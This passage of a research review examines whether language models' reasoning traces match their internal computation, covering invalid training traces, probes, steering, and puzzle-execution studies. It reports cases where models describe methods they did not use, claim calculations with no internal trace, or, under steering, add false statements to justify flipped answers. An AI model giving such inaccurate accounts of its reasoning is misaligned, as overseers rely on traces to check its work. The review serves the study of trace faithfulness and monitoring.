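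Serial computation doesn't explain why swapped traces helped so much on familiar mazes, since the traces add no usable results there either. The extra tokens may give the model more room to compute in parallel. In a 2024 experiment cited by Puduppully and colleagues, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman replaced written reasoning with meaningless filler tokens. Accuracy fell only slightly on a task that splits into independent parts, but the filler could not replace ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

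Swapped arithmetic traces brought no benefit, even though they are full of correct sums modulo 23, which every problem needs. This counts against another possibility, that models learn general facts from swapped logs, such as which cells are neighbours.

Two experiments would test the serial explanation directly. The first would give the swapped maze models mazes that need much longer searches, a test Valmeekam and colleagues report only for correct traces. If the explanation is right, the swapped models' accuracy should fall sharply. The second would give the swapped arithmetic models problems with an unfamiliar structure but few operations, which they should solve well.

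### Efficient and inefficient traces for the same task

A valid trace can still be a poor one to learn from. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko et al., 2025) compares traces from two correct methods of finding the shortest route through a graph. The graph has up to seven layers of points, and each link from one layer to the next has a length from 1 to 5. Both kinds of trace list partial routes with their total lengths and end with a shortest route.

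The efficient method, dynamic programming, finds the lowest-weight path to every point in one layer before moving on to the next. The inefficient method, depth-first search, follows one path as far as it can and then goes back to try alternatives. When it finds a lower-weight path to a point, it has to redo the paths that continue from there.

In one published example, the depth-first trace first follows a single route to the destination, with running costs of 2, 4, 6 and 8. It then goes back and eventually finds a route that costs 4. The dynamic-programming trace first lists the three possible opening moves, at costs of 2, 2 and 1, and reaches the same total of 4 in 16 steps, compared with 24 for the depth-first trace. On average, the depth-first traces were about 75% longer.

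Alberghi and colleagues trained models with 28.5 million parameters on the same number of tokens from each kind of trace. The depth-first model's traces were longer, so it was trained on about a third fewer graphs, yet it was better at finding the shortest path in new ones. The gap was larger when both models were trained on about 200,000 graphs.

Trace length did not explain these results. Traces that explored partial routes in random order were longer than the dynamic-programming traces, but the model trained on them was the worst of the three. Repeating every dynamic-programming step immediately made those traces longer than the depth-first ones and slightly lowered accuracy. When the repeats came at random points instead, the model often got stuck in loops. It found the cheapest route only 18% of the time when it always chose the most likely next token, and 81% of the time when it chose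 with some randomness.

The researchers' explanation is that depth-first traces are easier to predict, because each step usually extends the one before. The depth-first model was also more confident about its next token. But the dynamic-programming traces listed the routes within a layer in random order, which no model can predict. Testing traces with a fixed order would show whether dynamic programming itself is harder to learn or just this way of writing it down.

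In this study, valid steps and correct answers improved together. The depth-first models often changed suddenly early in training. The share of steps with the right cost rose from 33% to 97%, the share that built on the best partial routes rose from 50% to 98%, and the models became better at solving new graphs. This is some evidence that learning the steps correctly can matter, at least when the training traces match their problems.

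The result means that the efficient algorithm a contest problem's author has in mind may not be the easiest one for a model to learn from worked examples. A trace that keeps backtracking may reflect the algorithm the model learned most easily, and every step in it can still be valid.

### What an invalid trace leaves open

Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their work is that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that their experiments do not measure whether a trace is faithful. Valmeekam and colleagues also qualify their claims, saying that intermediate tokens can have a meaning that people understand but don't need one.

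If a step reads the wrong quantity but gets the right value, the model may still have used that value as written. Only altering the step would show whether it did.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, made such alterations in a very small arithmetic task. Each example had a problem, one written step and an answer, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96, with all arithmetic modulo 97. If a researcher changes the 18 to 20, a model that uses the written step should answer 1, while a model that ignores it should still answer 96.

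When few of the written steps in the training data contained random errors, the models followed the altered step. Above a certain error rate, they ignored it and calculated the answer from the problem. With errors in 10% of the steps and 1% of the problems, a model first learned to follow the step, then became uncertain whenever the step contradicted the problem, and finally ignored the step. With these rates reversed, the model kept following the step.

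Swapped traces are an extreme case of such errors because every step is wrong for the problem. It therefore makes sense that models learn to answer without them. The same result suggests that a model trained on correct traces does use what it writes. However, the task has only one intermediate step, and a model may use some steps of a long trace and ignore others.

### Larger models

Puduppully and colleagues say that their models are too small and synthetic to support direct extrapolation to frontier systems. Their percentages don't carry over to those systems, but their finding that correct answers can come with invalid traces does. This happened even though every training trace was valid and the model had no incentive to hide anything.

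The claim that the content of training traces hardly matters looks weaker in larger models. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with correct A* traces in plain English, swapped traces or no traces. On depth-first mazes, the model solved 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with no traces and 76.6% with swapped traces. On drunkard's-walk mazes, the corresponding figures were 53.4%, 61.5% and 38.1%.

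They describe these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, since the swapped version did far better than Qwen3-8B did before fine-tuning, when it solved only about 1% of depth-first mazes. But training without traces is the fairer comparison, and the swapped version did worse than that on four of the five types of maze. Correct traces helped most on depth-first mazes, which were unfamiliar but similar to the training mazes.

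In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a model four times as large, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They damaged about 4,600 traces from another reasoning model in various ways, then fine-tuned Qwen on them. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
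| Correct | 66.3 |
| Traces that reached a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Wrong answers and wrong numbers in the traces did little harm until no digits were reliable, but putting the steps in the wrong order removed the whole benefit. Differences of two or three points mean little because one of the four sets has only 30 problems, but the effects of wrong ordering are much larger. A large model can therefore learn from traces with many local mistakes, as long as each step follows from the last. This result differs from the one with swapped mazes, where the traces had no connection to the problem.

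Other fine-tuning studies also find that errors in training traces are tolerable. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models trained on incorrect traces for a question-answering task gave the best final answers, though models trained on correct traces were better at the intermediate steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong final answers can be better training material than correct ones written by people, perhaps because they are closer to what the model would write. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested edits to finished traces at answering time, rather than during training, and found that reordering the lines made almost no difference.

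The most relevant finding for checking a large model's traces is that, in both the mazes and the arithmetic, traces were reliable on familiar problems but much less so on longer ones, even when the answers were correct. Checking the arithmetic model only on problems like those in its training data would have revealed almost no errors. A sample of traces from contest problems should therefore include the hardest problems the model solves, with a separate error rate for each level of difficulty.

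## Comparing the stated method with the model's internal computation

A checker can show that a step in a trace is invalid, but not what the model computed instead. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it produces at each layer as it processes each token. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of this work uses open models.

### Reading and changing activations

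A probe is a simple predictor that takes activations as its input. Suppose a researcher records the activations x at the end of many prompts and notes whether each resulting program used binary search. A common kind of probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the prompts that led to binary search. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain information about the method.

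A model may not use the information that a probe recovers from it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on bracket sequences, where the model has to track how many brackets are still open. A probe recovered this number with 82% accuracy, but the model answered every problem wrongly. A probe can also learn to solve the task itself instead of finding something the model has computed. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) mentions this as the reason for control tasks, which measure how well a probe predicts meaningless labels.

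Interventions test whether the model uses the information. Steering adds a vector to the activations, often the difference between two group averages:

v = average x before binary-search programs − average x before double-loop programs

x′ = x + αv

The number α scales the vector added to the model's activations. Patching instead replaces activations with those from a run on a different input. If either intervention changes the output as predicted, the model probably uses the information. Adding any large vector can disrupt a model, so researchers also try random vectors of the same size.

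### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" without written working. They trained a network that is easier to interpret to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, often respond to a recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers mapped how the features influence one another, then tested such maps by changing features in the original model.

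For this sum, they found two paths working in parallel. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer. Any estimate within 4 of the true sum would give the same result.

The researchers then had the model give the sum in one word and asked how it got the answer. It described the school method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. But the same features as before had produced the 95. The description is roughly right about the last digit, since both methods rely on 6 and 9 making a number that ends in 5. It is wrong about the tens digit, which came from the estimate, not from a carried 1.

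An intervention in a different text supports the last-digit path. The "6 plus 9" features were also active in a citation to the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 implies the year 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced them with "9 plus 9" features, the predicted year changed to 1998, which has the last digit expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

The model explained the sum after answering, so the case doesn't show that a model ignores the carries it writes down while solving a problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic without writing out the steps.

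Anthropic also describes two cases in which Claude wrote its reasoning before the answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no internal evidence of it. The second finding is weaker because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

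### Carries in a written calculation

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition that a model works out in a trace. Dalton tested three successive training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Probes recovered the carries from the activations about equally well in the first and last stages.

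Dalton then tried to change a carry inside the model. In 36 + 42, for example, an extra carry into the tens column should turn 78 into 88 and leave the last digit alone. Steering along the probe's direction did not have this effect. A second method, which learns which part of the activations to swap between two problems, produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases for the first stage and 8 of 64 for the last. Direct patching produced it in none of 64 cases.

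The carries written in the trace had a clearer effect. Dalton blocked the model's access to one passage of its trace at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the last stage, blocking passages about carries changed the predictions more than blocking randomly chosen ones. Perhaps the model reads the carry from the trace, so changing an internal copy does little. But Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

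The middle stage was similarly sensitive to passages about carries but showed no comparable gain in accuracy. A model can therefore depend on what it writes without becoming much more accurate.

### Predicting whether a program will be correct

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tests whether a model's activations, before it writes any code, predict if its program will pass. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and a probe read its activations at the last token of each prompt.

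The result is an AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen passing task higher than a randomly chosen failing one. If two passing tasks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failing tasks score 0.6 and 0.2, the passing task scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The model passed 178 of the 444 tasks. The probe's AUC was 0.881, averaged over 50 random divisions of the tasks into training and test sets. This means that, given one passed and one failed task from a test set, the probe would rank them correctly about 88% of the time. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe's AUC was still 0.842.

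This doesn't show that the model had already chosen an algorithm, because the probe predicted success, not the method. In the running example with n up to 2,000, a double loop and a binary search both pass, so they would get the same label. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty, so a probe that detected only how hard a task looks could do well. Di Cicco also ran no intervention, so the study doesn't show whether the model used the information.

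Some of the information that probes find in a model's activations may also be available in its visible text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports probes on a model that reuses its layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, the probes predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. But they did not clearly outperform a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text.

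Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, found similar information in models that edit code over many steps. Their probes identified, with an AUC of up to 0.83, whether the current code passed its tests, and predicted the outcomes of edits up to about 25 steps ahead better than chance. These probes also predicted whether the code would succeed, not which algorithm the model chose.

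### Decisions that can be predicted before the trace

Other researchers have predicted a model's final answer, though only for yes-or-no questions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small chat models four kinds of these questions. Just before the reasoning began, probes predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 when the question was whether a sentence contained an anachronism, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

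Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, which fits Shah and Farquhar's view that traces matter more when a model needs them. But the pattern doesn't hold across models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on this task, with accuracy rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet its answers were the easiest to predict beforehand.

Steering often reversed the models' answers, and the altered traces sometimes included a false statement to support the new answer. In one example, the trace called the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. The effect was much weaker in a reasoning model.

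*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined two reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. Probes predicted these decisions before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on each of two sets of tasks. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction of the change. Steering with vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

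In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally declined. With steering, it wrote in its trace that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and it called the tool.

Both studies kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning. The reversals therefore show that these directions can influence a decision, but not that the model had made the decision before it began to write. A stricter test would change the activations only at the end of the prompt.

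### Comparing activations with several candidate algorithms

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked which of several algorithms best explains a model's internal states. Their task used hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose hidden state changes from step to step and produces a visible symbol each time. For instance, the hidden state could be the weather and the symbol whether a neighbour carries an umbrella. They gave the language model only the symbols and had it predict the next one.

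| Candidate | What it uses to predict the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Bigram | The last symbol and what usually follows it |
| Soft n-gram | The last few symbols, with weights learned from the sequence |
| Spectral | A running state, updated using counts of short sequences |
| Oracle | The probability of each hidden state, calculated from the true rules of the process |

The researchers first compared the predictions of 12 language models with those of known algorithms on 75 versions of the task. No algorithm matched the models on every version. For each candidate algorithm, they then calculated the values it would hold at a given point and trained a probe to recover those values from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B.

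To test whether the model used the values the probe decoded, the researchers took two sequences, A and B. While the model processed A, they made the smallest change to its activations that would cause the probe to output B's values. If the model relied on the decoded values, its prediction should change to the one B's values imply.

When the latest symbol almost revealed the hidden state, this worked for all the candidates. When the symbols were noisy and the hidden state changed slowly, the bigram values were still easy to recover, but changing them had essentially no effect on the prediction. Changing the soft n-gram values had the strongest effect. In the earliest layers, a probe could recover the oracle's probabilities, but even replacing the whole activation there did not change the prediction as expected.

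Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the answer from recent symbols rather than carrying out the statistically optimal calculation. Their experiment can only rank the algorithms they tested, so an untested algorithm might fit better.

The same approach could distinguish the two methods in the running example when a model works out the answer itself. After processing 4, 9, 5, 7, the quadratic method has stored the lengths 1, 2, 2, 3, while the faster method has stored the endings 4, 5, 7. The approach would be less useful when the model writes a program, because a model can write a double loop without working through its steps.

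### Networks that solve a problem in their own way

In *Beyond Semantics* and the iGSM experiments, the researchers knew which algorithm had produced the training traces, but not what a network following it would look like inside. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) addressed this with neural compilation, which sets a network's weights directly so that it carries out a chosen algorithm exactly. They could then compare the compiled network with one that had learned from examples.

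They used graph neural networks, which store a list of numbers for each point in a graph and update it with information from neighbouring points. The networks learned depth-first search, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards, one layer of neighbours at a time. Bellman-Ford finds the shortest routes by repeatedly improving its estimates of their lengths. The table gives average accuracy on graphs larger than those in training.

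| Algorithm | Trained with intermediate steps | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The intermediate steps were no help, though small differences in the table mean little because the first column combines runs with slightly different settings.

Saldyt and Kambhampati measured faithfulness by checking whether a network could predict the algorithm's intermediate steps and whether it drew information from the same neighbours as the compiled version. The networks for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford resembled the algorithm at first and then diverged from it, though their answers were mostly right. Across the trained networks, accuracy was not strongly related to faithfulness.

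Neither measure is conclusive. As the researchers acknowledge, a network may have the right internal state but fail to use it to predict the next step. The compiled network is also only one way to implement the algorithm, so a network with a different attention pattern could still carry out the same steps.

Depth-first search remained much harder to learn than breadth-first search, even when the researchers simplified the depth-first training steps and made the breadth-first ones as long. They suggest that networks learn algorithms more easily when many steps can happen at once. Alberghi and colleagues' language models learned well from depth-first traces, but those models wrote out the steps one at a time.

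### The experiment that would settle the matter for code

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that predicts a model's algorithm from its activations before the trace begins, then alters those activations and compares the resulting trace and program.

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) come closest to this comparison in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. Each prompt had a task description followed by an ending that was the same for every task. After the model read the prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored while reading the ending. They then edited this stored information.

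One edit switched between iteration, which repeats steps in a loop, and recursion, in which a function calls itself. The researchers calculated it from other combinations of task and programming language:

edit = average of (state for recursion − state for iteration)

The edit caused recent Gemma and Qwen models to write working programs that used the chosen strategy. It had no such effect on Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. The experiments covered four tasks that the models could already solve without the description.

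Recursion and iteration can express the same algorithm, so switching between them is a smaller change than replacing a double loop with binary search. The prompts used to calculate the edit specified the strategy, so the edit may work like an instruction rather than a choice the model made on its own. The success measure covered only the program, not whether a trace described the strategy correctly.

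In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count an internal state as a plan only if it causes the later output and also shapes the text that leads up to it. A model that plans to write "accountant", for example, should write "an" before it instead of "a". Finding information about the later output inside a model does not show that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested held information about upcoming text at a line break but did not rely on it there.

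For code, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect several hundred problems that both a quadratic method and a faster one can solve within the limits.
2. Sample 50 traces and programs for each problem, and record the method in each program.
3. Train a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict how often the model uses the faster method. Test it on new problems, and compare it with a language model that reads only the prompt.
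4. Change the activations at that token towards the other method, then let the model write without further interference. Use random vectors of the same size as a control.
5. Identify the method in the trace and in the program separately.

The probe has to predict the share of programs that use a given method because the activations at the end of a prompt are the same for every sample. If 30 of 50 programs use binary search, those activations contain no information about which 30. An even split would be evidence that the method was not fixed before the model started writing.

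Narula and colleagues' tasks could help with a pilot because they come with a tool that automatically classifies the algorithm in each program. The classifier labelled 87 of 100 checked programs correctly, so even perfect predictions would seem to contain errors. The 11 tasks, each with its own set of algorithms, would also be too few to test a probe on unfamiliar problems.

Suppose the model normally chooses binary search, and the researcher pushes its activations towards the double loop:

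| Method in the trace | Method in the program | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Double loop | Double loop | The early state influenced the method, possibly through the trace |
| Binary search | Double loop | The early state influenced the program without appearing in the trace |
| Double loop | Binary search | The early state influenced the trace but not the program |
| Binary search | Binary search | The model did not use this state, or the change missed the relevant part of it |

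If the trace and the program both switch to the double loop, the researcher can keep the altered activations but replace the new trace with the original binary-search one. If the program then returns to binary search, that would show that the activations influenced it through the text of the trace. If it still uses a double loop, the early state can determine the method even when the trace describes a different one.

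## Testing whether a model can carry out the algorithm it names

In a programming contest, a model only has to write a program, and a computer then carries out the algorithm. A model can also carry out an algorithm itself by writing each step in its trace. To find the longest increasing subsequence of 4, 9, 5, 7, 2, 6, for example, it can read the numbers in order and, after each one, update a record of the smallest number that ends an increasing subsequence of each length. A ten-line program can do this for a list of any length, but a model writing out the steps needs one update per number, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

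Models are often much better at writing a program than at carrying out its steps. Suppose a trace proposes binary search and gives 4 as its result on the sample list, when the correct answer is 3. If the model often makes such mistakes with algorithms it can program correctly, the wrong result is only weak evidence against the plan. A correct result doesn't prove that the model carried out the steps, since it may have reached the answer another way.

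### The puzzle experiments of 2025

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of n disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help and no disk ever on top of a smaller one. To free the largest disk, a solver first moves the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg. The solver then moves the largest disk and puts the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

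T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

That is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
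| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter traces, although most were still far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Their first wrong move usually came early, at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. Claude sometimes got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

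Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as it did without the algorithm. They concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps, since carrying out a given method should take less work than finding one. That conclusion is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, where the pseudocode determines every move. But the Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a search that tries each possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck. A model following it would still have to find the solution, so the Checker Jumping test doesn't measure execution alone.

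### Output length and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiments mostly measured limits on output length. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen disks take 82,000, which is over the limit. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also noticed that the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which had no solution because the boat held only three people.

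Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, a list of 32,767 moves. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, though the trial was small.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. The length objection is weaker. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the models would have reached their output limit, and suggests that the models stopped early. But stopping early doesn't explain why, with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

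Shojaee and colleagues also reject the program as a substitute test, because standard solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the training data. This is a good reason not to treat the program as proof of understanding, but it doesn't make the list of moves a better test, since a person who knows the method perfectly could also lose their place among 1,023 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

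On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four people, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The smaller puzzles have far fewer solutions, so the difficulty lies in finding one rather than in writing out many moves.

### How small errors add up

A model's accuracy can drop suddenly as puzzles get larger even if it follows the method equally reliably at every size. Suppose it gets each Tower of Hanoi move right with probability p, independently of the others. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the model completes it with probability p raised to that power. A first mistake at around move 100 suggests that p is about 0.99, which gives a 73% chance of completing five disks and a 0.003% chance of completing ten. To complete ten disks half the time, the model would need to get 99.93% of moves right.

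This calculation is too simple, because Claude's accuracy on five disks was nearly perfect, not 73%. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a curve that stays flat for longer and then falls faster. They assume that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up over a long text until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. The predicted accuracy is

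a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. For q = 2 this reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 1/40,000, for example, accuracy is 98% at 100 steps, 63% at 200 and 22% at 400. If mistakes were independent, 98% accuracy at 100 steps would mean about 93% at 400. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even when the noise rate stays constant.

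Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. For Tower of Hanoi, they supplied a rule that gives the disk for each move directly. The solver writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists of moves, following the predicted curve. The fit makes accumulated noise a plausible explanation, but the researchers chose r and q separately for each curve and did not observe the noise inside a model.

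The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did fit when the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model normally uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, watching it add short numbers would not show how it adds long ones.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, a working strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move at a time. Each request contained only the current position. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got any given move wrong at most 8% of the time. Errors this rare disappear when the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. Pushkin and Abbé cite Meyerson and colleagues, who used a similar method in 2025 to complete a million-step task without a mistake.

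In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. Voting fails on such moves because most of the votes are for the same wrong move. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour but only 16% with 12.

The models had usually picked a good move and then copied the new board incorrectly, with one checker too many or too few in a long row of the same colour. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, which might prevent this error, but they did not test the idea.

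Another method tested also prompts the model for the next eight moves whenever the votes disagree, and combines predictions made from neighbouring positions. With it, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models of 2025 had collapsed at around 24 moves. Much of the improvement may come from the better strategy in the prompt and from the outside program that split up the work and counted the votes, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

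### Predicting what a program does

A trace on a contest problem often includes a dry run, with the model working through its program on a sample input. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill on 427 correct Python programs from two coding benchmarks. Each program had five ordinary inputs, five extreme ones (such as very long strings) and two invalid ones. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the result correctly in 85% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and type of input.

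The researchers then read the failed traces and sorted the errors into nine types. The shares below come from their combined counts for valid inputs, which total 1,400 errors.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 47.9% | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 9.1% | Reading the wrong part of a list |
| Misreporting the output | 8.3% | Building "aaayyyaba" correctly but reporting "aaayyyaab" |
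| Skipping statements | 8.1% | Leaving out updates inside a loop |
| Failing to verify or follow the logic | 7.1% | Treating 2,639 as prime |
| Misreading the input | 6.9% | Getting the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 6.4% | Judging a false condition to be true |
| Built-in functions | 3.9% | Giving the wrong result for a hash function |
| Hallucination | 2.4% | Reporting a runtime error that doesn't occur |

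Control flow errors, which are mistakes about which line of the program runs next, rank second in the paper's text but seventh in its own counts, so most of the errors were of other kinds. The programs that the models got wrong also had fewer branches, on average, than the ones they got right. Both results suggest that the models usually followed the program's logic but made mistakes in the details.

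When Abdollahi and colleagues supplied the correct value at the point of a computation error and let the model continue, 258 of 439 wrong answers (59%) became right. In some of the remaining cases, the model did not use the value or made a new error.

This study examined only failed predictions, so it can't show whether correct predictions came from correct steps. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, for a program's output and for values partway through its execution. The models sometimes predicted the output correctly but gave wrong intermediate values, which Gao and colleagues call superficial execution. The models were also inconsistent across programs that do the same thing in different code.

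The questions about intermediate values were separate from the question about the output, so a wrong answer about an intermediate value doesn't show how the model predicted the output. Some of them asked for the value at a particular step, such as step 22, which a model can get wrong by miscounting the steps.

### Answers that the trace does not produce

Counting identical items by adding one for each is about the simplest algorithm there is. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and recorded the length up to which each model usually gave the exact count. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. In 77 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, turning it on left the median unchanged, though the typical model used 224 times as many tokens.

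Dai and Fan then read the reasoning behind 697 wrong answers. In 434 of them (62%), they could not derive the model's answer from the visible text. Some of these traces broke off or contradicted the answer, and others contained no counting. One model answered 36 for a sequence of 37 and referred to "multiple checks" without writing any out.

They also sorted all 697 wrong answers by what had gone wrong:

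| What went wrong | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model fixed on a number first, or described counting without doing it | 104 |
| It counted a list of its own making instead of the one in the prompt | 247 |
| It counted the real list but slipped | 151 |
| It kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens, or never delivered its answer | 195 |

Correct answers could also be unconnected to the written reasoning. Of 80 correct answers on sequences longer than a model could usually count, 30 came without a completed count. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was the correct number. The model may have had a good internal estimate or been lucky, but the number did not come from the written tally.

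For some of the models, the released text is only a summary of the trace, so a count missing from the summary may still be in the full trace.

The same kind of detachment is less likely on most contest problems. In a control experiment, Dai and Fan gave three of the models long tasks in which every step had its own label, such as following a chain of words where each points to the next. One model that could count only 89 identical items followed chains of about 300 links. Their explanation is that a model can write down its place in a chain of different words and find it again, but can't tell one "a" from another. This explanation also fits the miscounted checkers. Raju and Netrapalli found a similar effect in multiplication, where labelling each digit with its place made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without labels.

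The numbers in a longest increasing subsequence problem usually differ, which helps a model keep its place in the list. A list with long runs of equal numbers would be harder to work through by hand, even though the program is the same.

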